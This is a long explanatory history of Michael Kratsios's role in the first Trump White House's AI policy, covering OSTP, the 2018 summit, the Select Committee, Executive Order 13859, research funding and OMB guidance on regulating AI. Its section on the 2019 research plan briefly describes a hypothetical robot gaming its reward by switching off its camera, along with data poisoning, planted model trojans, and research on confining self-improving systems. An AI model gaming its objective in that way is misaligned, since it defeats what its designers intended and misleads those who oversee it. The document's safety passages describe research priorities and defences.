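# Michael Kratsios and the First Trump White House's AI Program, 2017–2020

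## The White House science office, the 2018 AI summit and the Select Committee

Michael Kratsios (born 1986) is an American technology official who led artificial intelligence policy in Donald Trump's first White House and has directed the White House science office since March 2025. Between 2017 and 2020, he and his colleagues set up a committee to coordinate federal AI research, prepared the executive order that launched the American AI Initiative, and pressed agencies to regulate AI lightly. The program had little money or legal force of its own. The parts that have lasted best are those Congress wrote into law, in a defense bill that Trump vetoed for unrelated reasons. The program's effects on research spending and regulation are harder to establish, partly because many agencies never published the plans the White House had requested.

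### What the White House offices can do

Congress created the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) in 1976 to advise the president on science and help coordinate research across agencies. The office is small and received about $5.5 million a year from Congress in this period. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2020), the OSTP director has no direct authority over federal agencies or over the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which prepares the president's budget and issues guidance that agencies must follow.

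OSTP therefore influences research funding through OMB. The two offices first send agencies a joint memorandum on research priorities. Agencies then draft their budgets, with advice from OSTP, and submit them to OMB. OSTP does not review the drafts before agencies submit them, but afterwards it joins OMB in checking them against the president's priorities. OSTP can argue for its priorities throughout this process but has no power to decide. The president, the OMB director and the Cabinet make the final choices, and the resulting budget is only a request to Congress.

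The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) is the cabinet-level body through which the White House coordinates science policy. The president formally chairs it, but the Congressional Research Service notes that it rarely meets with the president or Cabinet members present, and that OSTP and agency staff do its work through committees and subcommittees.

President Clinton created the NSTC in 1993 by executive order, an instruction to the executive branch based on powers the president already has under the Constitution or existing law. An order cannot appropriate money, and a later president can revoke it. Congress must pass a statute, which then stays in force until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down. OSTP exists because of this difference. President Nixon abolished its predecessor in 1973, and President Ford chose to create the replacement through legislation.

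Statutes about research usually *authorize* a sum, which means they permit Congress to fund a program up to that level. But the agency can spend only what Congress later *appropriates*, which may be less, or nothing.

### The inheritance from 2016, and an emptier office

The Obama White House left its successors a fair amount of AI policy work to build on. In May 2016 the National Science and Technology Council chartered a Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence. The Office of Science and Technology Policy co-hosted four public workshops that year, on law and governance, AI for the public good, safety and control, and social and economic effects. It also invited written comments through its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which drew 161 responses, according to slides from the HPC User Forum, a supercomputing group. Two reports followed in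 October 2016: a policy report from the subcommittee, with 23 recommendations, and a strategic plan for federal AI research from a separate task force. A third report, on automation and the economy, came out in December.

OSTP's staff, which had grown to 135 under Obama, had fallen to 35 by the end of June 2017, Eos reported. CBS News counted 45 and quoted a White House official as saying the team had "naturally" streamlined around technology, science and national security. CBS also reported that the science division had no staff left. In *White House Science Office in Flux*, an administration official told Grant that this was false and that plenty of people with doctorates were still working on science there.

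OSTP's staff did shrink, but the headline comparison exaggerates the fall. Toward the end of the Obama years, about 70 of its people were fellows or staff on loan from other institutions, who come and go. By February 2020 the office was back up to 71 people, again with more than half on loan. The long vacancy in the director's post is harder to discount. The Senate did not confirm Trump's first OSTP director, the meteorologist Kelvin Droegemeier, until January 2019, two years into Trump's term.

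The administration had begun badly on AI. In early 2017 Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin said that AI's effect on jobs was "not even on my radar screen", and placed it 50 to 100 years off. That July, China's government announced a plan to build a domestic AI industry worth about $150 billion by 2030. In February 2018 The New York Times published a story headlined "As China Marches Forward on A.I., the White House Is Silent". The headline was fair as a description of public strategy but less fair to the budget process. In August 2017 Kratsios and the OMB director, Mick Mulvaney, had told agencies to prioritize machine learning and autonomous systems, and the February 2018 budget request named AI as a research priority.

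### Kratsios's posts

Kratsios joined the White House in March 2017 as deputy chief technology officer. He had worked at the investment firms of Peter Thiel, the Silicon Valley billionaire and Trump ally, and had been Thiel's chief of staff. Ted Wackler, a career civil servant, was formally the acting director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), but Kratsios was the political appointee who spoke for the office, and reporters began calling him its de facto head. A White House official instead described a "triumvirate" of Kratsios, Wackler and the general counsel, Rachael Leonard.

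Kratsios's background became an issue in the same month as the Times story. Scientific American's *Trump’s Science Advisor, Age 31, Has a Political Science Degree* contrasted him with predecessors who were physicists, and mentioned his work for Thiel. In the article's most substantial criticism, Neal Lane, a former science adviser to Clinton, argued that in a crisis a president needs one trusted person who can sort through competing scientific claims, and that Trump had no such person. That is a good argument against leaving the adviser's post empty during a hurricane or an epidemic. It is less relevant to whether Kratsios could get agencies and companies to cooperate on AI, and the technology industry seemed content with him. Dean Garfield, head of a trade group that represented Apple, Facebook and Google, said that after "a slow ramp up" the White House aides were "now focused on the right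 things".

Trump nominated Kratsios for a higher post in spring 2019, and on August 1 the Senate confirmed him as OSTP's associate director for technology. The president separately gave him the title of U.S. chief technology officer. From July 2020 to January 2021 he was also acting under secretary of defense for research and engineering, the Pentagon's senior research official. He then worked for Scale AI until Trump returned to office. The Senate confirmed him as OSTP director on March 25, 2025, by 74 votes to 25. Critics again pointed to his training, since he was the first nominee for that job without a doctorate.

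### The summit of May 10, 2018

Three months after the Times story, Kratsios hosted the "Artificial Intelligence for American Industry" summit. The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Summary of the 2018 White House Summit on AI for American Industry* (2018) reports that more than 100 people took part. They included representatives of 38 companies, among them Amazon, Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia, as well as firms that would use AI rather than make it, such as Ford, Land O'Lakes, Mastercard, Pfizer and United Airlines. Purdue University's *White House artificial intelligence summit includes Purdue expert* (2018) names eight universities, including Stanford, MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley. Officials came from the National Science Foundation, the intelligence director's office and eight departments. The White House did not admit the press and identified no guest from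 a privacy or consumer group.

Participants split into two rounds of sessions. One round took up questions common to every industry, namely research, the workforce and regulatory barriers. The other went sector by sector through food and agriculture, energy and manufacturing, finance, health care, and transportation and logistics. OSTP's stated takeaways follow that agenda closely:

- new partnerships between government, universities and industry could speed up research;
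- workers would need science education, apprenticeships and retraining, because AI would change or eliminate many existing jobs;
- heavy regulation would push innovation abroad, and the public needed to understand AI better;
- companies had useful applications to show one another.

These were more topics of discussion than decisions. Kratsios's speech that day contained more of the policy, especially on regulation. The administration's tone on employment also changed at the summit. A year after Mnuchin's remark, Kratsios told the guests that some job displacement was "inevitable" and that the government could not simply wait for the market to deal with it.

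The companies wanted fairly similar things from the government. Experts due to attend the summit told Romm and Harwell, in *White House will host Amazon, Facebook, Ford and other major companies*, that they would ask for new federal research money to keep up with China and for help training workers. Many firms had also long wanted access to government data. *White House to Create Artificial Intelligence Task Force* (Vanian, 2018) quotes a blog post by Ian Buck, who ran Nvidia's data center business, in which he wrote that there was "simply no replacement" for a significant increase in federal support for fundamental research at universities.

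The White House was forthcoming on data, and Kratsios spoke of opening the government's "vast troves" to researchers and widening access to the national laboratories. It was less specific about new money, pointing to funding requests already before Congress and to past growth. According to the White House fact sheet for the day, federal spending on unclassified research in AI and related technologies had risen by over 40 percent since 2015, well before Trump took office.

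Reactions were mixed. Garfield called the White House's attention "better late than never". In *Tech leaders push for more White House focus on AI* (O'Brien, 2018), John Holdren, Obama's science adviser, said the late start reflected a broader lack of commitment to technological advancement. Robert Seamans, a former Obama White House economist, saw "a huge missed opportunity up until this point" but did not think the United States needed a centralized approach.

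### The complaints about public access

The most organized objection to the summit concerned who had attended. In July 2018 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, and the U.S. policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery asked OSTP to give the public a formal way to contribute to the new Select Committee's work. ACM SIGAI's *White House OSTP Petition* (2018) counted about 75 individual signatories, and the number later rose to nearly 100. The American Association for the Advancement of Science and the engineers' association IEEE also signed. The petitioners also complained that the words "accountability", "transparency", "ethics" and "fairness" did not appear in the White House's account of the summit, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Groups Not Happy with White House AI Summit, Want RFI*.

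The critics were right that OSTP's summary says little about such questions. It mentions public trust in AI and opening data without compromising privacy, but goes no further. They were also right to contrast the summit with the open workshops of 2016. EPIC's *White House Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, a running record of the dispute, calls the summit a "secret meeting", but "closed" would be more accurate, since OSTP published the agenda topics, Kratsios's remarks and the committee's charter.

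The committee did not clearly break any rule by meeting in private. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires many advisory bodies to hold open meetings, but it exempts those whose members are all federal officials. EPIC later won a court ruling under that act against a different body, the National Security Commission on AI, whose members included people from Google and Microsoft.

In emails that EPIC (2018) obtained through a records request, Kratsios described the summit as "well received by industry and academia" and did not mention public participation. The closest thing to a reply came on September 26, 2018, when the National Science Foundation (2018) requested comments on updating the 2016 research plan. EPIC presented this as a result of its petition. The timing is consistent with this, but an update of a two-year-old plan might well have gone out for comment anyway, and the request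 covered only the plan, not the committee's wider work. In a March 2019 notice, EPIC called the petition a success but complained that a new White House AI website gave the public no way to take part.

### The Select Committee's charter

Kratsios announced the Select Committee on AI at the summit. Its charter, a three-page National Science and Technology Council document, gave it three co-chairs: OSTP; the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's university computing research; and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's long-range research agency. In 2018 Kratsios, France Córdova and Steven Walker filled those roles, respectively.

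The other members were the under secretary of commerce who runs the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the research chiefs of the Defense and Energy departments, and the director of IARPA, the intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA. The National Security Council, OMB and the office of the federal chief information officer sent representatives. Nearly all the member agencies funded or carried out research. The departments of Transportation, Labor, Agriculture, and Health and Human Services, which would have to deal with AI in cars, workplaces, farms and hospitals, had sent people to the summit. The charter gave them no seat, but the co-chairs could add them.

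The committee had five functions:

1. to help agencies plan and coordinate their AI research and keep one another informed;
2. to identify priorities that cut across agencies, including those critical to national security, and recommend options for the administration's research priorities;
3. to encourage agency programs and partnerships with universities and industry that would help competitiveness and jobs;
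4. to find ways of improving federal datasets for AI, and of opening data and computing power to outside researchers where the law allowed;
5. to work with other NSTC committees and help clear documents for release.

The charter describes the committee's functions with the verbs "facilitate", "identify", "advise", "recommend", "encourage" and "coordinate". None of these functions allowed the committee to approve or block an agency's budget, and none mentioned regulation. The charter was to expire on December 31, 2020, but the committee gained a basis in statute and continued under President Biden, according to the White House's *Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* page.

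Two levels of officials worked below the Select Committee. The Subcommittee on Machine Learning and AI, which dated from 2016, became its "implementation arm", with deputies and assistant directors as members. The subcommittee's leaders came from OSTP, the National Science Foundation, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Energy Department. Defense One's *Here's What the White House's AI Committee Will Focus On* (2018) reported that the Select Committee "established" this subcommittee at its first meeting, on June 27, 2018. But in May OSTP had described it as already existing, and NITRD, the federal program for computing research, used the word "reconstituted".

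At that first meeting, the committee approved a new bottom level, an interagency working group on AI research led by Henry Kautz, a division director at the National Science Foundation, and Jeff Alstott, a program manager at IARPA. People at this rank run grant programs and know what the other agencies are funding. The group reported to both the machine learning subcommittee and the NITRD subcommittee. Creating the group carried out a recommendation in the Obama administration's research plan.

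### What the committee could make agencies do

Kratsios told a U.S. Chamber of Commerce audience in 2018 that the government spends more than $150 billion a year on research, but that getting agencies to put money into a particular field is "a little trickier than you would imagine". According to FedScoop's *White House continues push for public-private collaboration on AI*, his remedy was "very strong signaling from the White House". These signals included the committee, the annual priorities memorandum and the budget request. An agency head who ignored them could expect a harder time from OMB at budget season, but few other consequences.

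The committee had no powers of its own, but it could still matter because some of its members did. Córdova and Walker could direct money within their own agencies, subject to what Congress had provided, and at the first meeting members discussed a new research partnership between the two agencies. OMB also took part, so the people who would later examine agency budgets had heard the same discussion. The Congressional Research Service cites reports from skeptics in the science policy community who would give the NSTC authority equal to the National Security Council's. Blevins (2023), in *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)*, still listed the effectiveness of federal science coordination as an open issue for Congress.

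There is little public evidence of what the committee did in its first year. The *Update from the National Science and Technology Council Select Committee* (2018), which OSTP issued after the committee's second meeting on November 30, 2018, reports that members had reviewed the public comments on the 2016 research plan, that the working group was to draft a new version, and that the committee had discussed how to track whether agencies carried the plan out. The new plan appeared in June 2019 and is the clearest product of the three-level structure.

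The update also lists achievements of the member agencies, such as a DARPA campaign for new AI research and the Energy Department's supercomputers Summit and Sierra, then the two fastest in the world. The committee should not get credit for these, because the Energy Department had ordered both machines in 2014 and OSTP did not claim that the committee had brought about any item on the list. Neither the update nor the reported readout of the June meeting mentions any sum that an agency moved into AI, or any duplicate program that it dropped, at the committee's urging.

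## Directing federal research: the 2019 executive order and research plan

The White House tried to steer federal research money through the Select Committee, an annual memorandum on research priorities, the president's budget request, an executive order and a national research plan. Officials could use each of these to ask agencies to favor AI, but only Congress could provide the money.

### The priorities memorandum

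The memorandum goes out in summer, more than a year before the start of the fiscal year it covers. Kratsios signed the 2017 edition because the post of OSTP director was vacant, as the American Institute of Physics noted in *White House Releases R&D Priorities for Its Next Budget Request*.

*FY 2019 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities* (Mulvaney and Kratsios, 2017) put national security, economic growth and job creation first, with AI lower down. According to SSTI's *Administration R&D memo emphasizes basic science*, the section on prosperity named six technologies for agencies to emphasize: autonomous systems, biometrics, energy storage, gene editing, machine learning and quantum computing. AIP reported that Kratsios also signed the 2018 memorandum.

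The White House later claimed that Trump was the first president to make AI an administration research priority. This is true at best in a narrow sense, since the Obama administration had published a national plan for AI research. Policy experts quoted in Eos' *White House R&D Priorities Differ from Its Budget Requests* complained that the White House's own budget proposals did not reflect the memorandum's goals. Even an agency that followed the memorandum could have less to spend.

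### What Executive Order 13859 required

Trump signed the order on February 11, 2019, launching the American AI Initiative. The White House's *Executive Order 13859* (2019) set six objectives:

1. sustain investment in AI research, in collaboration with industry, universities and allies;
2. give researchers better access to federal data, models and computing power;
3. reduce barriers to the use of AI while protecting security, civil liberties and privacy;
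4. develop technical standards that limit vulnerability to attack and support public trust;
5. train AI researchers and users through apprenticeships, skills programs and education;
6. protect the American advantage in AI from strategic competitors and foreign adversaries.

The order required the heads of agencies that fund or perform research to treat AI as a research priority, "as appropriate to their respective agencies' missions", and to budget an amount that fitted this priority. An agency head could meet that requirement with almost any figure. The reporting duty was stricter. Within 90 days of receiving its appropriation each year, an agency had to identify its AI research programs, estimate what it would spend on each, and send this information to OMB and OSTP through NITRD, the federal computing research program.

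The order gave OMB 90 days to ask the public which federal datasets and models needed better access or quality, and 120 days to update its guidance on how agencies catalog their data and source code. Agencies had 180 days to consider improvements to the data that researchers most wanted, and had to identify any privacy or security problems in releasing it. The order also directed the departments of Defense, Commerce, Energy, and Health and Human Services, along with NASA and the National Science Foundation, to give AI work priority on their high-performance computers where appropriate. The Select Committee was to recommend ways for federally funded researchers to use commercial cloud computing.

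The order required agencies that give educational grants to consider AI a priority within existing fellowship and service programs, from high school to early-career faculty, with preference for American citizens where the law allowed. It also called for a federal plan on technical standards, OMB guidance on regulating AI, and a possibly classified plan for protecting American technology.

The order specified no funding amounts, and agencies were to carry it out "subject to the availability of appropriations". It therefore brought no new money, as critics objected, but that objection would apply to any executive order on research. Whether later budgets changed matters more.

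### How officials revised the research plan

Work on a new research plan had begun before the order. In August 2018 the administration directed the Select Committee to update the 2016 plan, and a request for comments followed in September. Researchers, professional societies, advocacy groups and individuals submitted nearly 50 responses. One came from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2018), a scholarly society with over 3,000 members. Many respondents endorsed the 2016 plan's approach, and none asked the government to drop any of its seven strategies, but they wanted more attention to trustworthy AI, usable datasets, the workforce and partnerships with companies. Agencies also did their own reviews.

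The result, the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019), appeared on June 21, 2019 with a covering letter from Kratsios. It is largely an annotated edition of the 2016 plan. It keeps the 2016 wording of the seven strategies, with an update in a shaded box at the top of each and a warning that some of the older details might be out of date. Some of the people were also the same. Lynne Parker, who had co-chaired the task force behind the 2016 plan, was OSTP's representative on the NITRD subcommittee by 2019.

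The eight strategies are:

1. make long-term investments in AI research;
2. develop effective methods for people and AI systems to work together;
3. understand and address the ethical, legal and societal implications of AI;
4. ensure that AI systems are safe and secure;
5. develop shared public datasets and environments for training and testing;
6. measure and evaluate AI through standards and benchmarks;
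7. better understand what research workforce the country needs;
8. expand public-private partnerships.

Only the eighth was new. The plan justified it by citing the rapid growth of privately funded AI research and the many respondents who had asked for closer work with companies. It is in slight tension with the rest of the plan, which directs federal money toward work that industry is unlikely to fund. Kratsios raised the same concern in his letter, writing that federal investments should not unnecessarily duplicate those of industry.

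Kratsios wrote that the plan set an expectation for the government's overall research portfolio but did not define agendas for particular agencies. The plan also stated that it deliberately made no recommendations on policy or regulation. Its sections on safety and ethics therefore cover what scientists should study and place no obligations on companies that build AI.

### Safety and security in the plan

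Strategy 4 starts from a requirement in the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016): before an AI system goes into widespread use, someone needs assurance that it will operate safely and under control. The 2016 plan gives four reasons why this assurance is hard to get. These include that a system may meet conditions its designers never considered, that its behavior may become difficult to predict if it keeps learning after release, and that its users vary in how they respond to it.

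The remaining difficulty is *goal misspecification*. Human aims are hard to translate into computer instructions, so the goal programmers give a system may differ from the one they had in mind. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no dirt could earn its reward by switching off its camera.

The 2016 text also calls for better *verification*, or checking that a system meets its formal specification, and better *validation*, or checking that it meets the user's actual needs. Both are necessary because the robot could pass the first check and fail the second. For systems that run unattended over long periods, the text suggests research on machines that can assess, diagnose and repair themselves.

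The 2019 box deals mainly with attacks and how to defend against them. It describes three ways in which an attacker can exploit a machine-learning system:

- with *adversarial examples*, which are inputs altered so that the system misreads them, the attacker makes it do the wrong thing;
- with *data poisoning*, which means corrupting the training data, the attacker makes it learn the wrong thing;
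- with *model inversion*, which means working backward from a model to the data behind it, the attacker makes it reveal the wrong thing.

The first two ideas were not new. The 2016 plan already mentioned "contaminating" training data and making subtle changes to an object so that a system misidentifies it, such as using prosthetics to fool facial recognition. The 2019 plan added the standard names and the threat to privacy, and acknowledged that technical solutions "remain elusive". Its new requests were for developers to consider safety at every stage of a system's life, including after release; for algorithms with provable guarantees against whole classes of attacker; and for new verification techniques to establish that a system does what it should "and no more".

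The box lists three recent research programs. IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, had announced two in December 2018: TrojAI (Trojans in Artificial Intelligence), on detecting hidden behavior that an attacker has planted in a trained model, and SAILS (Secure, Assured, Intelligent Learning Systems), on preventing models from leaking their training data. In February 2019 DARPA had announced GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception), on defenses against deceptive inputs. All three concern deliberate attackers. They predate the plan, so they are evidence of agencies' existing concerns, not of the plan's influence. The only other items in the box are federal guidance on automated vehicles and a Pentagon commitment to AI safety, so it includes no research program on goal misspecification.

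Strategy 4 ends with a passage on long-term safety that is the same, word for word, in both editions. It raises the possibility of "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI system makes substantial changes to its own software without human programmers. The passage calls for four kinds of research to keep such a system safe:

- self-monitoring, to check that the system still behaves consistently with its designers' original goals;
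- confinement, to prevent its release while people are evaluating it;
- value learning, by which a system infers what its users want instead of relying on explicit instructions;
- frameworks of values that the system provably cannot undo by modifying itself.

The survival of this passage in a Trump administration document is weak evidence that anyone there believed it, because the 2019 plan kept nearly everything from 2016. The new box is better evidence. It calls for methods of evaluating and containing AI that "scale to match the capability and complexity of AI", and for ways to test the safety of "increasingly powerful systems". Someone involved in the update evidently took the long-term problem seriously enough to write something new about it. But neither the old passage nor the new one came with a budget or a deadline, or named an agency to do the work.

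### What happened to the money

The order's reporting rule produced its first official count of AI research funding in September 2019. The National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD Supplement to the President's FY2020 Budget* (2019) put the request for civilian AI research in fiscal 2020, the year beginning in October 2019, at $973.5 million. Of this, $654.4 million was for "core" AI, or projects that agencies classified primarily as AI. The rest was for AI work within other categories, such as robotics or data management.

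The figures below come from this supplement and the next two years' supplements, except the 2021 enacted total, which comes from FedScoop's report. "Enacted" means the amount Congress provided.

| Fiscal year | Core AI ($ millions) | All civilian AI research ($ millions) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2018, actual | 560.3 | no comparable total |
| 2019, actual | 627.7 | 1,114.6 |
| 2020, requested | 654.4 | 973.5 |
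| 2020, enacted | 654.9 | 1,118.3 |
| 2021, requested | 912.0 | 1,502.5 |
| 2021, enacted | 954.9 | about 1,500 |

The fiscal 2020 request raised core AI funding by under 2 percent from the previous year's estimate. Agencies had drafted those budgets before Trump signed the order, so it was hardly responsible for the small increase. Congress also provided nearly the same total for 2020 as for 2019. However, NITRD's accounts show AI research at ARPA-E, the Energy Department's agency for experimental energy technology, falling from $170.2 million to zero. Excluding ARPA-E, the total rose by about 18 percent.

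The large increase came in the request for fiscal 2021, which the White House published in February 2020. In *President Trump's FY 2021 Budget Commits to Double Investments in Key Industries*, the White House promised to double civilian research spending on AI and on quantum information science by 2022. According to Vanian (2020), in *White House proposes big increase in A.I. and quantum spending*, that would bring combined spending on the two fields to over $2 billion a year. The White House reported a 54 percent increase for AI over its request for 2020, but the increase over what Congress had provided for that year was 34 percent. More than four-fifths of that net increase was for the National Science Foundation, whose AI research would grow from $509.7 million to $831.2 million.

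Congress provided about as much for AI in total as the White House had requested, but distributed it differently. The National Science Foundation received $357.6 million for core AI, about $100 million less than requested, according to NITRD (2021). New money reached AI research after the order, but the order's contribution can't be separated from that of the yearly memorandums, which had included the same request since 2017, or of Congress's own interest in AI.

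The most visible new spending was on the National AI Research Institutes, university-led centers that each bring several institutions together around one theme. In August 2020 the National Science Foundation and the Agriculture Department announced the first seven, on subjects including weather forecasting, the foundations of machine learning, education, chemistry and farming. Each was to receive about $20 million over five years. Together the seven would receive about $28 million a year, or about 2.5 percent of civilian AI research spending in fiscal 2020. The fiscal 2021 budget request included money for more institutes. It proposed a $75.5 million increase for AI in agriculture, most of it for institutes and related research grants.

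### Cuts elsewhere, and the trouble with the totals

The same budget requests would have funded AI partly at the expense of other science. The fiscal 2020 request would have cut National Institutes of Health funding by 13.9 percent overall. It would also have cut computing research at the National Science Foundation by $90.4 million, with core AI the only category to grow. For 2021, the White House proposed cutting the Energy Department's efficiency and renewables office by 75 percent, which would have reduced that office's AI research from $63.2 million to $4.3 million. NITRD described the 2021 request for all federal computing research as 18 percent higher than the previous request, but it was 2.4 percent lower than what Congress had provided for 2020.

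Congress accepted the increases for AI but rejected most of the cuts to computing. It provided about $7.2 billion for computing research in fiscal 2021, compared with the $6.5 billion requested. Part of the difference comes from a category that NITRD later added to its accounts, but the total exceeds the request even without it.

Growth in AI research itself is harder to measure because agencies kept changing what they counted. The National Institutes of Health first estimated its core AI research for fiscal 2019 at $236.7 million, then a year later reported $52 million for the same period. The Agriculture Department's figure for that year rose from $1.3 million to $45.1 million. NITRD later revised total core AI for fiscal 2020 from $654.9 million to $797.5 million. Core AI rose by 46 percent in fiscal 2021 when measured from the old figure, but by only 20 percent when measured from the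 revised one. Kratsios called the accounting "extraordinarily complicated and taxing on the agencies", according to Federal News Network's *Trump budget projects doubling federal AI research spending by FY 2022*.

Comparisons with the Obama years are even less reliable, since the 2019 supplement warns that its figures are not comparable with any from earlier years. In September 2019 Federal News Network described the new figure of nearly $1 billion as almost double what the government had spent three years earlier. Yet the 2016 plan had put unclassified federal research in AI-related technologies at about $1.1 billion in 2015, so the two official figures would show a decline if they were comparable.

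Defense spending has a similar problem. The White House announced $459 million for AI research at DARPA in fiscal 2021, up $50 million, and $290 million for the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. But Bloomberg Government's *Finding Artificial Intelligence Money in the Fiscal 2020 Budget* looked at 254 AI-related activities that had continued from the year before and found that over 70 had no recognizable AI component in the earlier request. Some may have added AI to existing work, while others may only have been relabeled as AI.

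It is also unclear whether the government met the pledge to double spending. In August 2020 OSTP announced that the government was on track, in a release that AIwire republished as *White House Releases New Federal AI and QIS Investment Numbers* (2020). For AI alone, doubling the fiscal 2020 request would have meant about $1.95 billion in 2022. Trump had left office by the time that budget was due, and President Biden requested $1.7 billion. The yearly count that the order began has continued, and NITRD now puts civilian AI research in fiscal 2023 at $3.1 billion. That is more than three times the original baseline, but it came under a different president and Congress, and agencies may not have been counting the same things.

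## Limiting regulation: Kratsios's argument and the guidance to agencies

The White House has more control over regulation than over research spending. Most agencies must send significant rules to OMB's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) before issuing them, so they have good reason to follow OMB's guidance on when to regulate. At the May 2018 summit, Kratsios gave his reasons for regulating AI lightly, and OMB turned much the same reasoning into guidance two and a half years later.

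### The argument of the 2018 speech

Kratsios told his guests that the most significant thing the government could do was often "to get out of the way". According to the Office of Science and Technology Policy's published text, he said the administration was "not in the business of conquering imaginary beasts" and would not accept international commitments "rooted in fear" of worst cases. He did not say which dangers he considered imaginary. He argued that barriers drive innovation abroad, that central rules cannot keep pace with technology, that most of AI's benefits and challenges are still unknown, and that America's great inventions came before their regulation.

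Kratsios used drones as his example of innovation moving abroad. They were delivering medicines in Africa, he said, but "what saves lives in Rwanda is banned in Raleigh". The Rwandan service belonged to Zipline, a Californian company that had gone where it was allowed to fly. But if a company that moves abroad still sells to American hospitals or banks, American rules still govern how they use its product. Kratsios could answer that companies learn by operating, and that the country that allows early trials gains the expertise. This supports permitting trials more than it supports having no rules. In March 2019 a Raleigh hospital began moving medical samples by drone, under a pilot program that Trump had ordered in 2017 and that the federal aviation regulator supervised.

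The claim about pace is most convincing for rules that tell engineers how to build a system. A regulator can instead set a required result, such as a maximum error rate, and leave the method to the company. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had kept up in one case cited in the White House's fact sheet for the summit. A month before the summit, the agency had approved the first AI device for medical diagnosis, which detects an eye disease caused by diabetes. Software that changes after approval is harder to regulate. In late 2020, the FDA was still considering how to let companies update such devices with new data, according to Brookings' *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms*.

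Kratsios also said that ignorance of AI's effects was "no excuse for preemptive government intervention". But some harms were already known. Less than two months before the speech, a self-driving Uber test car had killed a pedestrian in Arizona. That February, the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had shown that commercial facial-analysis software made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Kratsios could leave such harms to existing law, since courts and regulators already deal with road deaths and discrimination.

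Unprecedented dangers are a bigger problem for Kratsios's argument. If nobody knows how severe they are, regulators can't assume they are small, and waiting for evidence is a poor policy if the first failure could be irreversible. But people can imagine a worst case for any new technology, and a government that acted on all of them would permit very little. This is a good reason to demand evidence before restricting AI, but it doesn't justify avoiding the testing that would produce that evidence.

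Lastly, Kratsios pointed out that the government had not regulated aviation before the Wright brothers flew, and he made similar points about Edison's lightbulb and Bell's telephone. The Wrights did fly first, in 1903, and Congress did not require pilot licenses and aircraft safety certificates until the Air Commerce Act of 1926. But aviation companies had lobbied for that law because crashes were putting off passengers and investors. This history suggests that regulation can help an industry grow, as OMB also accepted in its final guidance.

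The dates also weaken Kratsios's analogy with aviation. He called AI "still in its infancy", but in the same speech he traced the field to 1956, which made it 62 years old, and many of the companies in the room already used or sold it. Aviation was 23 years old when Congress regulated it. The analogy is a much stronger argument against restricting inventors and researchers than against regulating products already in wide use.

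### What he said about jobs

Kratsios was more willing to act in advance on employment. He called some job displacement inevitable and listed measures to help workers adapt: industry-recognized apprenticeships, better rural broadband for online study, and a proposal to let people use Pell grants, the main federal grants for low-income students, for short retraining courses. He also cited at least $200 million a year in federal grants for science and computing education, and $300 million from companies.

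He presented the problem partly as a shortage of skilled workers. Unemployment was 3.9 percent, and he said more than 500,000 computing jobs were unfilled. A displaced truck driver may not be able to fill a programming job, however, and he gave no estimate of how many jobs AI would eliminate. Still, he accepted here that the government should prepare for a harm before its size was clear, an approach he resisted elsewhere in the speech.

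### How the argument became guidance

Executive Order 13859 gave OMB 180 days to issue guidance on regulating AI. OMB published a draft in January 2020 and the final version, memorandum M-21-06, on November 17, 2020, more than a year late and two weeks after Trump lost the election. The memorandum covered AI outside government and went to every executive agency, including independent regulators.

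*Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* repeats much of the 2018 speech in more careful language. In it, OMB director Vought (2020) told agencies to avoid "a precautionary approach that holds AI systems to an impossibly high standard". He warned that rigid technical requirements would usually fail because AI changes so fast, and said that American rules should not disadvantage American companies. But he also wrote that narrow, evidence-based rules could help companies compete, which Kratsios had not conceded at the summit.

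Agencies were to consider ten principles:

1. public trust: promote reliable AI and address risks to privacy, rights and safety;
2. public participation: let people comment at every stage of rulemaking;
3. scientific integrity: base decisions on sound evidence and be open about an application's weaknesses;
4. risk assessment: decide which risks are acceptable instead of trying to remove them all;
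5. benefits and costs: compare AI with the system it would replace, and consider who gains and loses;
6. flexibility: set performance goals and avoid prescribing designs;
7. fairness: consider whether an application increases or reduces unlawful discrimination;
8. disclosure: consider whether people need to know when and how AI is in use;
9. safety and security: consider these throughout design and operation, including the risk of malicious use;
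10. coordination: work with other agencies so that policies are consistent.

Before regulating, an agency had to identify the problem, explain why it needed federal action, and check whether existing federal, state or local rules, or private action, already dealt with it. If the benefits of a new rule would not justify its costs, the agency could do nothing or choose a milder measure, such as guidance, a pilot program with waivers, or voluntary standards. If it chose to regulate, it had to compare the costs and benefits of the alternatives and treat riskier applications more strictly. Vought also told agencies that they could use their powers against conflicting state laws that prevented a national market.

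For a program that reads eye scans for signs of disease, the FDA might identify the problem as one of information, since patients cannot judge the program's accuracy. It would find that medical device law already requires a review, so a general AI rule would add little. But existing law might not adequately cover updates that companies wanted to make after approval. The FDA could either write a rule or run a pilot to collect data on updated versions. In weighing a rule, it would compare the program's mistakes with those of the doctors it assists or replaces, and count the diagnoses that patients would miss if the program stayed off the market. Since a missed diagnosis could cause someone to lose their sight, the FDA would also consider whether a doctor should check the results.

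One of the memo's best ideas is to compare AI with existing practice, because regulators who demand perfection from a machine may leave people with something worse. But a program that is better on average may be worse for a particular group, so an agency would also need to apply the fairness principle.

Brookings approved of the focus on sectors and risk but objected that the principles worked as a checklist agencies had to complete before writing any new rule. Its commentary listed areas that already needed attention, including hiring software, algorithms that allocate health services, and self-driving vehicles. It also doubted that OIRA's small staff had the expertise to review AI rules. The complaint about the checklist is largely fair, because an agency had to justify regulating but did not have to explain why it was leaving a known harm alone. The plans that agencies had to submit show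 the same imbalance, since Vought asked them to report barriers to the use of AI but not harms from it.

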